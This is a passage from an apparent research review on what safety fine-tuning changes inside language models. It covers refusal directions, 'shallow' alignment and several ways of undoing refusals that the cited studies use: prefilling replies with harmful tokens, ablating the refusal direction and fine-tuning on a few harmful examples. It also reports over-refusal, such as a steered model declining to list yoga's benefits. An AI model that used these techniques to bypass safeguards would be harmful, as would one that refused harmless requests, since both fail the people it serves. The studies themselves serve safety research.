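Most of the weakening came from training the other outputs. When Samanta and colleagues started from the suppressed networks and trained only the other 15 outputs, the length of B's vector still shrank to 0.0025. When they also left B out of the inputs, the length stayed at 0.2. B was independent of the other features, so it could only add crosstalk to their reconstruction, and training reduced that crosstalk by shrinking B's vector. So an item that training at first only suppresses might fade as training on other things continues.

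Samanta and colleagues warn against carrying these results over to language models. Their experiments don't establish that unlearning works the same way there, or that a weakened signal is gone. Their explanation also depends on B being independent of the other features. If B were correlated with them, as knowledge of poisons is with knowledge of medicine, the network might keep part of B.

### Removing part of an update

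Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, tested a similar repair on a language model, but for facts instead of refusals. They began with a small associative memory in which all the keys share a component. It first learned old facts, then new ones whose answers came from a different half of the vocabulary. Because of this overlap between keys, the new training moved all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers.

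Recall of the old facts collapsed, but at the lowest point, the right answer for most of them still ranked first within their own half of the vocabulary. As training on the new facts continued, recall partly recovered and then slowly declined. The memory keeps the length of its internal vectors fixed, so a large common shift leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the memory had learned the individual new facts, the shift interfered with recalling them too, and training reversed it. The later decline came from small changes specific to each fact, which kept accumulating.

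Palit and colleagues saw recall of old facts collapse and then partly recover when they trained OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on facts about invented people. They then subtracted the strongest single direction, one outer product, from the change that training had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost recall, while subtracting a random outer product of the same size had no effect. Like the partial recovery in some of Zucchet and colleagues' runs, this recovery happened without retraining on the old facts, so it can't be fresh learning.

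When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself, but the same subtraction restored most of it. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and training does not reverse it. They tested only one pretrained language model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

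## What does safety fine-tuning change inside a model?

Researchers can study what fine-tuning changes by comparing a model before and after. The early studies mostly used small networks trained on artificial tasks, because researchers knew exactly what those networks could do before fine-tuning.

### Wrappers

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a's, which it could already do, and adding one.

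After such training, the network counted a's badly. But if the fine-tuning had been gentle, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and weakened the new one. Deleting neurons can hardly teach a network to count, so the old ability must have survived. A simple probe could also still read the number of a's from the network's internal activity. Jain, Kirk and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper. This is suppression, because the network still computes the old answer.

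They also retrained the networks on the old task. They write in their summary that old abilities return after "only a few gradient steps", but recovery took longer in the counting task. Networks whose pretraining included a lot of counting b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those whose pretraining rarely included it took about 3,000, only a third fewer than the 4,500 taken by a control that started from a network trained to count b.

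To test something closer to ordinary language, they trained models to write simple children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to leave out twists. The control was a model whose pretraining data contained no stories with twists. In one comparison, both models started from the same rate:

| Steps of training to write twists | Twists trained away | No twists in pretraining |
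|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The percentages are probably rough. All but one in the full results are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

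### A change that responds to unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial version of safety training. Each input paired a task with an object, as a request might pair "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". Only some pairs were unsafe, just as asking how to design a bomb is unsafe but asking about the history of bombs is fine. The network first learned to carry out every task. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a form of unlearning then taught it to give an empty reply to the unsafe pairs.

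Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a matrix ΔW, which contains everything that safety training changed. Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied this matrix in the last two feed-forward layers. It responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its outputs pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix barely used. This tendency was much weaker after ordinary fine-tuning.

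This looks like adding. Suppose the original matrix contains the term akᵀ, where k is the key of an unsafe input. To cancel that term, training has to subtract something in the direction a, which the matrix already uses. A change of the form ukᵀ, with u at right angles to all the old outputs, leaves akᵀ alone and adds a new signal that later layers can turn into a refusal. In the one-matrix model of the earlier sections, each training step also subtracted some of the old answer, but a network with several layers has other ways to lower its loss.

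The new signal gave unsafe inputs a distinctive pattern of activity. After safety training, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, while the main direction for safe inputs accounted for 12%. When Jain, Lubana and colleagues increased ΔW beyond its trained size, a network with supervised safety training resisted attacks better and still handled safe inputs well.

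The network could still answer disguised unsafe inputs. When it did, their internal activity resembled that of safe inputs, and ΔW, the part added by fine-tuning, had little effect on it. So the network could still perform the unsafe tasks whenever ΔW's effect was weak.

In a test with 500 instructions, similar clusters of safe and unsafe requests appeared in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. But this test compared the base models with their chat versions, which differ by all the training after pretraining, so only the artificial setup isolates the effect of safety training.

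### How DPO avoids toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a clear case of suppression in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer language model from 2019. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched the feed-forward layers for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of the vectors they found made insults and swear words more likely.

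Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic value vectors and their keys barely changed. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

The inputs to those layers had changed instead. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to move the inputs away from the toxic keys. Suppose an input has an inner product of 2 with a toxic key, so the layer adds 2v to its output. If the shift lowers the inner product to 0.5, the layer adds only 0.5v, even though the key and v haven't changed.

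To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues slightly edited seven of the toxic keys so that they responded more strongly. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The edit contained no toxic text, so the toxic material must still have been in the weights.

In the counting networks, by contrast, a few neurons did the suppressing. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads the change more widely because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

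GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and avoiding swear words is a different task from refusing a request. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons only partly explains what DPO does. DPO may also suppress toxicity in other ways.

### One refusal direction or several?

Most of the evidence about refusals themselves comes from a model's internal activity. At each layer and token, this activity is a vector. Subtracting the average vector for many harmless requests from the average for many harmful ones gives the direction in which the two groups differ most on average.

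*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found a single refusal direction this way in each of 13 open chat models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing activity along that direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding activity made them refuse harmless ones too. With the added activity, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

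An associative memory might well behave like this, because refusals share a value and a later layer can produce them from that one signal.

However, a model can have many directions that pass the same test. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for them in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions with no negative weights.

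Several directions in a model's activity can each look like the only refusal direction when tested alone. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activity add up to more than 1.5, and a harmful request sets both to 1. The sum is 2, so the model refuses. If we block the first number, the sum falls to 1 and the model no longer refuses. The same happens if we block the second number, or any direction in between.

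Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers may combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where intervening on one doesn't affect the others. They found several that controlled refusals, which suggests the models have more than one mechanism for refusing.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for refusals based on safety and content rules were more similar to each other. But steering a model along any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all the kinds share, with other features shaping the style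 of each.

Recognising harm also seems separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction just after it. A jailbreak could stop a model from refusing while its activity still represented the request as harmful. If pretraining already teaches a model to recognise harm, safety training may only have to connect that recognition to a refusal.

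### Is the refusal direction new?

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two models made from it, one given only supervised fine-tuning and one given Meta's full post-training.

Du and colleagues found that training a base model into a chat model barely changed where it used its knowledge of facts. They mapped this by swapping internal activity between true statements and false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The maps for the base and chat models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on every dataset. Inserting activity from the base model into the chat model also worked, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that the later training added new ways of representing facts and kept the old ones usable.

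The internal signal for truth also survived. A probe trained on the base model to distinguish true statements from false ones worked about as well in the chat model as a probe trained on the chat model itself, with differences of less than 4 percentage points.

Refusals were different. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests and the chat model refused 98%, and their refusal directions had little in common. Blocking the base model's direction in the chat model only lowered its refusal rate to 95%. Blocking the supervised model's direction lowered the rate to 36%, and blocking the chat model's own direction lowered it to 1%.

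This result favours the view that safety training adds something to the model, though this may be mostly a connection. The base models in the earlier work already separated harmful from harmless requests along the chat model's refusal direction. Du and colleagues also cite a study in which that direction could make base models refuse. So the direction may exist before safety training but play little part in a base model's few refusals.

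The training method also affects how the refusal direction changes. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on ordinary replies, on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and with a preference method called ORPO. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. In all three models, training with reasoning gave the most distinctive direction.

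The parts of the model that most affected refusals also varied with the training method. In Llama, the largest effect came from a single attention head after training on ordinary replies, and from a late feed-forward layer after training with reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward layers. The way DPO bypasses the toxic vectors in GPT-2 may therefore not be how safety training works in general.

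The behaviour of the Llama models differed just as much:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary replies | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Replies with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |

This test used harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. The high refusal rates look like the crosstalk we expect when many keys share one value, although the training on ordinary replies included 16,000 harmless examples. We should be careful with the ORPO row, because ORPO needs pairs of replies, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of prompts for it.

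### Do refusals have directions of their own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that safety training uses and nothing else needs, and found none in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Finding such directions would let developers protect them during later training without restricting what the rest of the model learns.

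One study took the difference between the weights of each base model and its aligned version, and ranked the directions in which the weights had changed most. It then trained the aligned model further, on either mathematics or harmful replies. It kept only the part of this new change that lay in the top-ranked directions, and compared its effect with that of a randomly chosen part.

The top directions in Llama 3.2 1B mattered for both harmful training and mathematics training, which would not be expected if they carried only safety. Harmful training raised a harmfulness score, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 2.80 to 3.51 when the top half of the directions was kept and to about 3.35 when a random half was kept. Mathematics training raised accuracy from 13% to 25% with the top half and to 22% or 23% with a random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour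 of any kind.

The results for Llama 2 7B are less even. Harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 2.61 with the top half of the directions, but only to about 2.1 with a random half. Mathematics accuracy rose from 20% to 26% with the top half and 25% with a random half, so the choice of directions hardly mattered. This looks to me like partial specialisation, and the paper's claim that the directions amplify both equally seems too strong for this model.

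Other tests support the main conclusion. When one-fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics, removing the top directions from the resulting weight change reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill together. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the different weight changes. Those from harmful training never overlapped most with those from alignment, although we would expect them to if harmful training undid alignment in a space that only the two shared. Repeating the weight tests on a model with DPO safety training gave similar results.

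Harmful prompts had no separate region in the model's internal activity either. In that activity, two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with a set of math problems.

That is compatible with the work on refusal directions, because the two kinds of study test different things. Refusals can depend on one direction that other behaviours also use, just as a doorbell can depend on a fuse that also supplies the hall lights. Removing the fuse silences the bell, but that doesn't show that the fuse supplies only the bell.

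The comparison of activity could also miss a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, because it looks at the directions in which activity is strongest. Suppose each request has one number for its topic, typically about 10 in size, and another that is +1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The topic number would account for about 99% of the total squared size (100 out of 101). Harmful and harmless requests would then share the same main direction and appear almost identical, even though the sign of the second number separates them perfectly.

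There is direct evidence that refusal directions affect more than refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that blocking the direction between the two averages lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. They then searched for a refusal direction that would disturb other behaviour as little as possible, but blocking it still lowered the score to 56.7. The cruder method of finding the direction therefore explains only part of the overlap. All seven models in this comparison scored at least slightly lower.

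Refusal seems to share more with other abilities in some models than in others. Nguyen and colleagues pushed their models' activity towards refusal and gave them 200 exam questions. In the Llama model trained on ordinary replies, accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the push must have disrupted the model's ability to answer, and the result is weak evidence about whether the facts were still stored. The corresponding Gemma model stayed between 53% and 55%. In Qwen, the damage depended on which layers they pushed.

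When behaviours share directions, it is hard to change one without affecting another. Later training can therefore change refusals even when the new data contains no harmful requests.

### Is there any sign of erasing?

The result closest to erasure comes from the counting networks. Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned them at one-hundredth or one-tenth of the pretraining learning rate. At the lower rate, probes could still recover the old count about as well as before. At the higher rate, probes did worse on networks whose pretraining had rarely included the new task.

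A second experiment used a transformer whose weights the researchers had set by hand, so they knew which letters it should attend to. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, it still attended to the letter a, although its new task was to count b. At the higher rate its attention changed, but only when it couldn't answer the training examples correctly by counting a and adding one. Training can therefore alter an old ability itself if the updates are large enough and adapting the old answer no longer works, which fits Lambert's view of heavy training.

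For full-sized models, these studies suggest that safety training adds and suppresses, but they can't rule out that it also erases. Du and colleagues tested facts about subjects such as cities, inventors and translations, which safety training has no reason to remove. They didn't test whether the chat model had lost knowledge that would help with a harmful request. The studies of refusal directions didn't measure how much of the model's earlier tendency to comply remained in the weights.

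Most work on refusal directions also looks only at what happens around the point where a reply begins. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* measured activity in the few tokens between the request and the reply, and Du and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". These measurements show how a model starts a refusal, but reveal little about what it would write if the reply had already begun differently.

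## Why does the change sit in the first words of a reply?

A chat model predicts each token of its reply from the request and the reply so far, so we can compare a safety-trained model's predictions with its base model's at every position. In early chat models, these predictions differed most over the first few tokens and were much closer after that.

### Comparing two models token by token

The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Give both models the same request and the same beginning of a reply. If the aligned (safety-trained) model gives the next token w a probability p(w) and the base model gives it q(w), then

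KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w))

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two models make the same prediction. Suppose there are only two possible openings, and safety training raises the probability of the refusing one from 10% to 99%. The KL divergence at that position is 2.2. If the models give two possible tokens 60% and 40% against 50% each at a later position, it is only 0.02.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on harmful answers to 330 requests. The KL divergence between each chat model's predictions and its base model's was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that training changes the model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal.

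The first few tokens have a large effect because the base model can already finish a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply opened with "I apologize, but I cannot".

The first words of a reply can also lead a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer. The Llama chat model almost never answered the harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply itself. When its reply already contained the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. If safety training had erased the harmful answers, the model could hardly have continued them.

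These models are old, but newer ones showed the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that starting a reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

Qi and colleagues attribute the change's position to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what it writes after one.

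### Confident continuations leave little to learn

That explains why training misses half-written harmful answers, but a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, and training covers all of them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, proved a theorem about why the later ones might matter so little. It rests on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to carry on in the direction the text has taken. The argument goes as follows:

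1. Assume that after some position in each training reply, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. After "I cannot fulfill your", for example, "request" is almost certain.
2. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly affect the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues put all the slopes of the probabilities with respect to the scores into a matrix, and show that its squared entries add up to less than 2ε.
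3. The scores depend on the weights. If a constant C limits how steeply they do so, the slope of the late probabilities with respect to the weights is below C√(2ε). Late positions therefore contribute little to a training step, and the step changes their predictions very little.
4. After that step, the assumption in step 1 still holds with a slightly larger ε, so the argument applies again to the next step. If the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps, the late predictions end up close to the base model's.

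The theorem covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The update formula for a single matrix gives the same intuition, since its step shrinks as the right answer becomes more likely. With η = 1, the step is 0.01 when the right answer has a probability of 99%.

Real models give the next token a much lower probability than the theorem requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to successive tokens in refusals and harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit in step 2 is 1, which has no effect because the quantity it limits is always below 1. The update formula still gives each such token a step of 0.5, and a long refusal contains many such tokens.

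Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because there are many ways to word the same thought. That is fair, since the wording can be uncertain even when it is clear whether the model will refuse. I think the theorem explains why later positions change less, but doesn't prove that they barely change.

If the direction of the text matters more than its position, harmful text should also have an effect late in a reply. Lyu and colleagues tested replies that began as refusals but later included a short piece of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time.

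### Or did training run out of signal?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also trace shallow alignment to weak gradients at later positions, but they think the position itself makes the gradients weak. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes only its own term, which reaches the weights through a longer chain of computation. On this account, safety training does not finish correcting the model at later positions, whereas on Lyu and colleagues' account the base model needed little correction there.

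Bach and colleagues found that the KL divergence in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at early positions to 0.5 at later ones, which is consistent with both accounts.

They also counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does. Replies to harmful requests had more of them than replies to harmless ones (45 versus 30 at early positions, 35 versus 25 later). I don't find this convincing evidence of unfinished learning. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. A harmful token that training has suppressed also counts as base-favored. The count also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from pretraining.

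To distinguish the accounts, we need late positions where the model gives the right token a low probability. Qi and colleagues had already created such positions by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training examples, the refusal came only after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The KL divergence at later positions rose a lot, and harmful continuations after 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model can evidently learn quickly at late positions when there is something to learn, which favours Lyu and colleagues' explanation.

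Still, one result from Bach and colleagues supports part of that explanation. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more, in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores. When a reply began with four tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method only amplifies a difference that training had already made, so training must have shifted the scores in the right direction at later positions, but by too little.

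### The reply so far is part of the key

In an associative memory, the key for the next token has to represent all the text so far, including the reply itself. Safety training stores a refusal under the key "request, empty reply". The key "request, half-written answer" is different, and it retrieves the refusal only to the extent that the two keys overlap. In the earlier toy example, an overlap below 0.44 was too little. A half-written answer also resembles the many explanations in the pretraining data, which the memory has learned to continue.

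This would explain why harmful text works in the middle of a refusal, since the text changes the key wherever it appears. Zhang and colleagues also took the special marker that opens a chat model's turn and inserted it again in the middle of harmful replies. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9b-it refused 0.4% of the requests in one test set without the extra marker and 90.8% with it. In safety training, the refusal usually comes right after this marker, so perhaps the marker moves the key back towards the one that holds the refusal.

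But this is an interpretation. None of these teams measured the overlap between the keys.

A direct test would start with a model that has not had safety training. For each request, we would record the inputs to the layers that matter most for refusing, once at the empty reply and once after, say, 20 tokens of various replies, some of them the start of an answer and others neutral remarks. We would then train the model to refuse at the empty reply only, and measure how far the margin for refusing shifted at each of the other points. The memory account predicts larger shifts where the inputs overlap more with those at the empty reply, even among replies of equal length. If length predicted the shifts just as well, the account would add nothing. The account also has to fit Qi and colleagues' results, in which most of the damage came within 5 tokens, so the overlap should fall steeply at first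 and then level off.

### Recognising harm later in the reply

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones, even when the model continues a harmful answer. They took conversations of both kinds, inserted the marker at various depths and recorded the activity there. The two kinds were hard to tell apart at the start of the reply but became easier to separate as the reply went on, presumably because a longer answer contains more evidence of whether it is harmful. Simple probes told them apart with over 99.5% accuracy.

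This worked only at the marker. At the latest word of the reply, harmful and harmless conversations became harder to separate with depth. So the model has the information but may make little use of it in ordinary writing. In a DeepSeek model, the probe's accuracy stayed near 100% even though inserting the marker was less effective at producing refusals. That fits the earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

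### Training refusals further into the reply

Several methods teach a model to refuse after a harmful start. In this table, each percentage is the share of harmful continuations when the reply already begins with part of a harmful answer:

| Method | Model | Ordinary safety training | Deeper training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals after part of a harmful answer (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.0% | 4.5% |
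| Penalties on base-favored tokens during training (Bach and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Refusals after harmful text inside a refusal (Lyu and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 80.4% | 11.0% |
| Staged-Competence | Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

The tests differ, so we can compare the numbers within a row but not between rows.

Training at one place in the reply helps less at others. When Lyu and colleagues reproduced Qi and colleagues' method, the model continued harmfully 9.0% of the time after 50 harmful tokens at the start of a reply, but 22.3% of the time when those tokens came inside a refusal. Lyu and colleagues' own method showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 11.0% at the start and 3.4% inside a refusal. Distance into the reply also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a Gemma model with deeper training refused only 58.1% of the time after 500 harmful tokens.

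*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes Staged-Competence, a method that trains a model with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, sorted from easy to hard. It uses no half-harmful replies. A pair is easy if, before this training, the model's own reply is already closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training has three stages, and after each stage the current model becomes the reference from which DPO measures change.

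Kumar and colleagues measured how much training lowers the log probability of each token in unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, the drop averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with the first method and about 8,000 times less likely with the second. Even 3.3 is a large change at such late positions, and more than the theorem would lead us to expect. DPO often lowers the probability of safe replies as well, so part of the drop may not be specific to harm. But the margin between safe and unsafe replies also grew to about 2.5 times its size under ordinary DPO.

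The new reference models may be part of the reason. DPO weights each pair by 1 − σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function, m is the margin gained over the reference and β is 0.1 in these experiments. The weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.02 once m reaches 40, so training nearly stops. A new reference sets m back to zero. The margin did jump at the start of each stage, but each stage also introduced harder examples.

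### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, so their first words no longer have to determine whether they refuse. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision such as "refuse" or "comply", and only then reply. The KL divergence between each model before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. This is more evidence against position as the main cause, because the largest change came where the model commits to refusing or complying, well after the first token.

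The decision mattered more than the assessment before it. When Ma and colleagues left out the decision but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test. When they forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even before training. On conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns, the full method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4%. Needless refusals on one test of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

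In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a longer-lasting change in their reasoning models. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to harmful requests and low on general tasks. The rewards may explain why the change lasted longer. Sun and colleagues rewarded safe reasoning, a safe and useful answer, and agreement between the two, while in one version of Ma and colleagues' training the reward depended on little more than the decision.

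### Does deeper mean more durable?

Depth measures where in a reply a model's predictions differ from the base model's, not how well that difference will survive further training or even whether it is stored in the weights. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes *SEA*, a method that optimises each reply as the model produces it. The KL divergence between the original and optimised replies was around 5 at most positions and close to 8 at some late ones, so a deep change can come from how a reply is produced.

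Qi and colleagues tested durability by training Llama-2-7B-Chat and their deeper version of it on new data, then measuring how many harmful requests each answered. They also tried two other protections on the ordinary model. One raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps. The other penalized changes to the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens of a reply and weakly after that.

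| New training data | Ordinary model | Gradual start | Gradual start and penalty | Deeper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 55.2% |

Deeper training helped in every row, but on harmless data a gradual start alone did about as well. Against harmful examples, protecting the first five tokens worked far better than deeper training.

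These tests used direct requests, where a model with deeper training can refuse at the start or after it has begun to answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the later refusals alone. After 100 tokens of a harmful answer, their Gemma model with deeper training refused about 90% of the time before it was trained on Alpaca, and 10% of the time after 50 steps of that training. A probe at the inserted marker still detected over 99% of such cases after 1,000 steps, so the Alpaca training had removed most of the late refusals but left the recognition of harm almost intact.

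## Why does later training, even on harmless data, undo refusals?

Developers often train a finished chat model further, for example on their own records of customer questions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known demonstration that this can undo refusals even when the new data is harmless. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat further, then tested them on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

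Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless data had a smaller effect. One pass through Alpaca, which has about 52,000 examples, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% in Llama. The models consistently lost some refusals more easily than others, including refusals of requests about malware and fraud.

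Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless. Neither suggestion explains how training on a harmless writing exercise could change a model's reply to a request for malware.

### Twenty-five training steps

Guo and colleagues did more damage with far less data. Their 100 Alpaca examples, in batches of 20 and repeated five times, amount to only 25 training steps. They also trained on 5,000 examples, and repeated both runs with LoRA's small corrections instead of changing all the weights:

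| Training on Alpaca | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful requests answered | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

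The models lost knowledge too, but later than refusals. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama did little better than guessing on MMLU. We therefore have to explain why the models lost refusals first.

The LoRA results more clearly separate the loss of refusals from the loss of general ability. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, Llama answered 44.8% of the harmful requests but lost only about 3 points on MMLU. After training on 100 examples, it refused slightly more than before. The same 100 examples can therefore remove most refusals or none, depending on the training setup. The comparison isn't exact, because the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size. Refusals may have survived LoRA training because the model learned less from it.

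Later training also undid refusals learned through preference training. A Llama model trained to refuse with DPO answered none of the harmful requests before this later training, 67.0% after 100 examples, and 67.9% after 5,000.

### Does the refusal survive inside the model?

According to Guo and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to represent harmful content, and safety training routes those representations to a refusal. They argue that later training undoes refusals by disturbing the last part of this route, while leaving the representations largely intact.

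Their best evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They compared the highest score among tokens that begin refusals (the refusal score) with the highest among tokens that begin compliant replies (the compliance score). In a Llama model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After the model was trained on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

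This looks like adding with the roles reversed, since the later training seems to have put a stronger compliant reply beside the surviving refusal. But base models sometimes refuse too, so we would need the same curve for a model without safety training to know how much of the refusal score came from that training.

Replacing the damaged model's activity with the undamaged model's gave weaker evidence about the location of the damage. Doing this at the final layer restored nearly all of the refusal margin, but it would have done so wherever the damage was. The opposite replacement, which made the undamaged model favour compliance, has the same weakness. Replacements in earlier layers restored less of the margin, which is more informative because it suggests that the damaged model's later layers can turn the undamaged model's activity into compliance. But those layers also read activity at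 earlier tokens, which the replacement left unchanged, so this doesn't prove that the damage is in the later layers.

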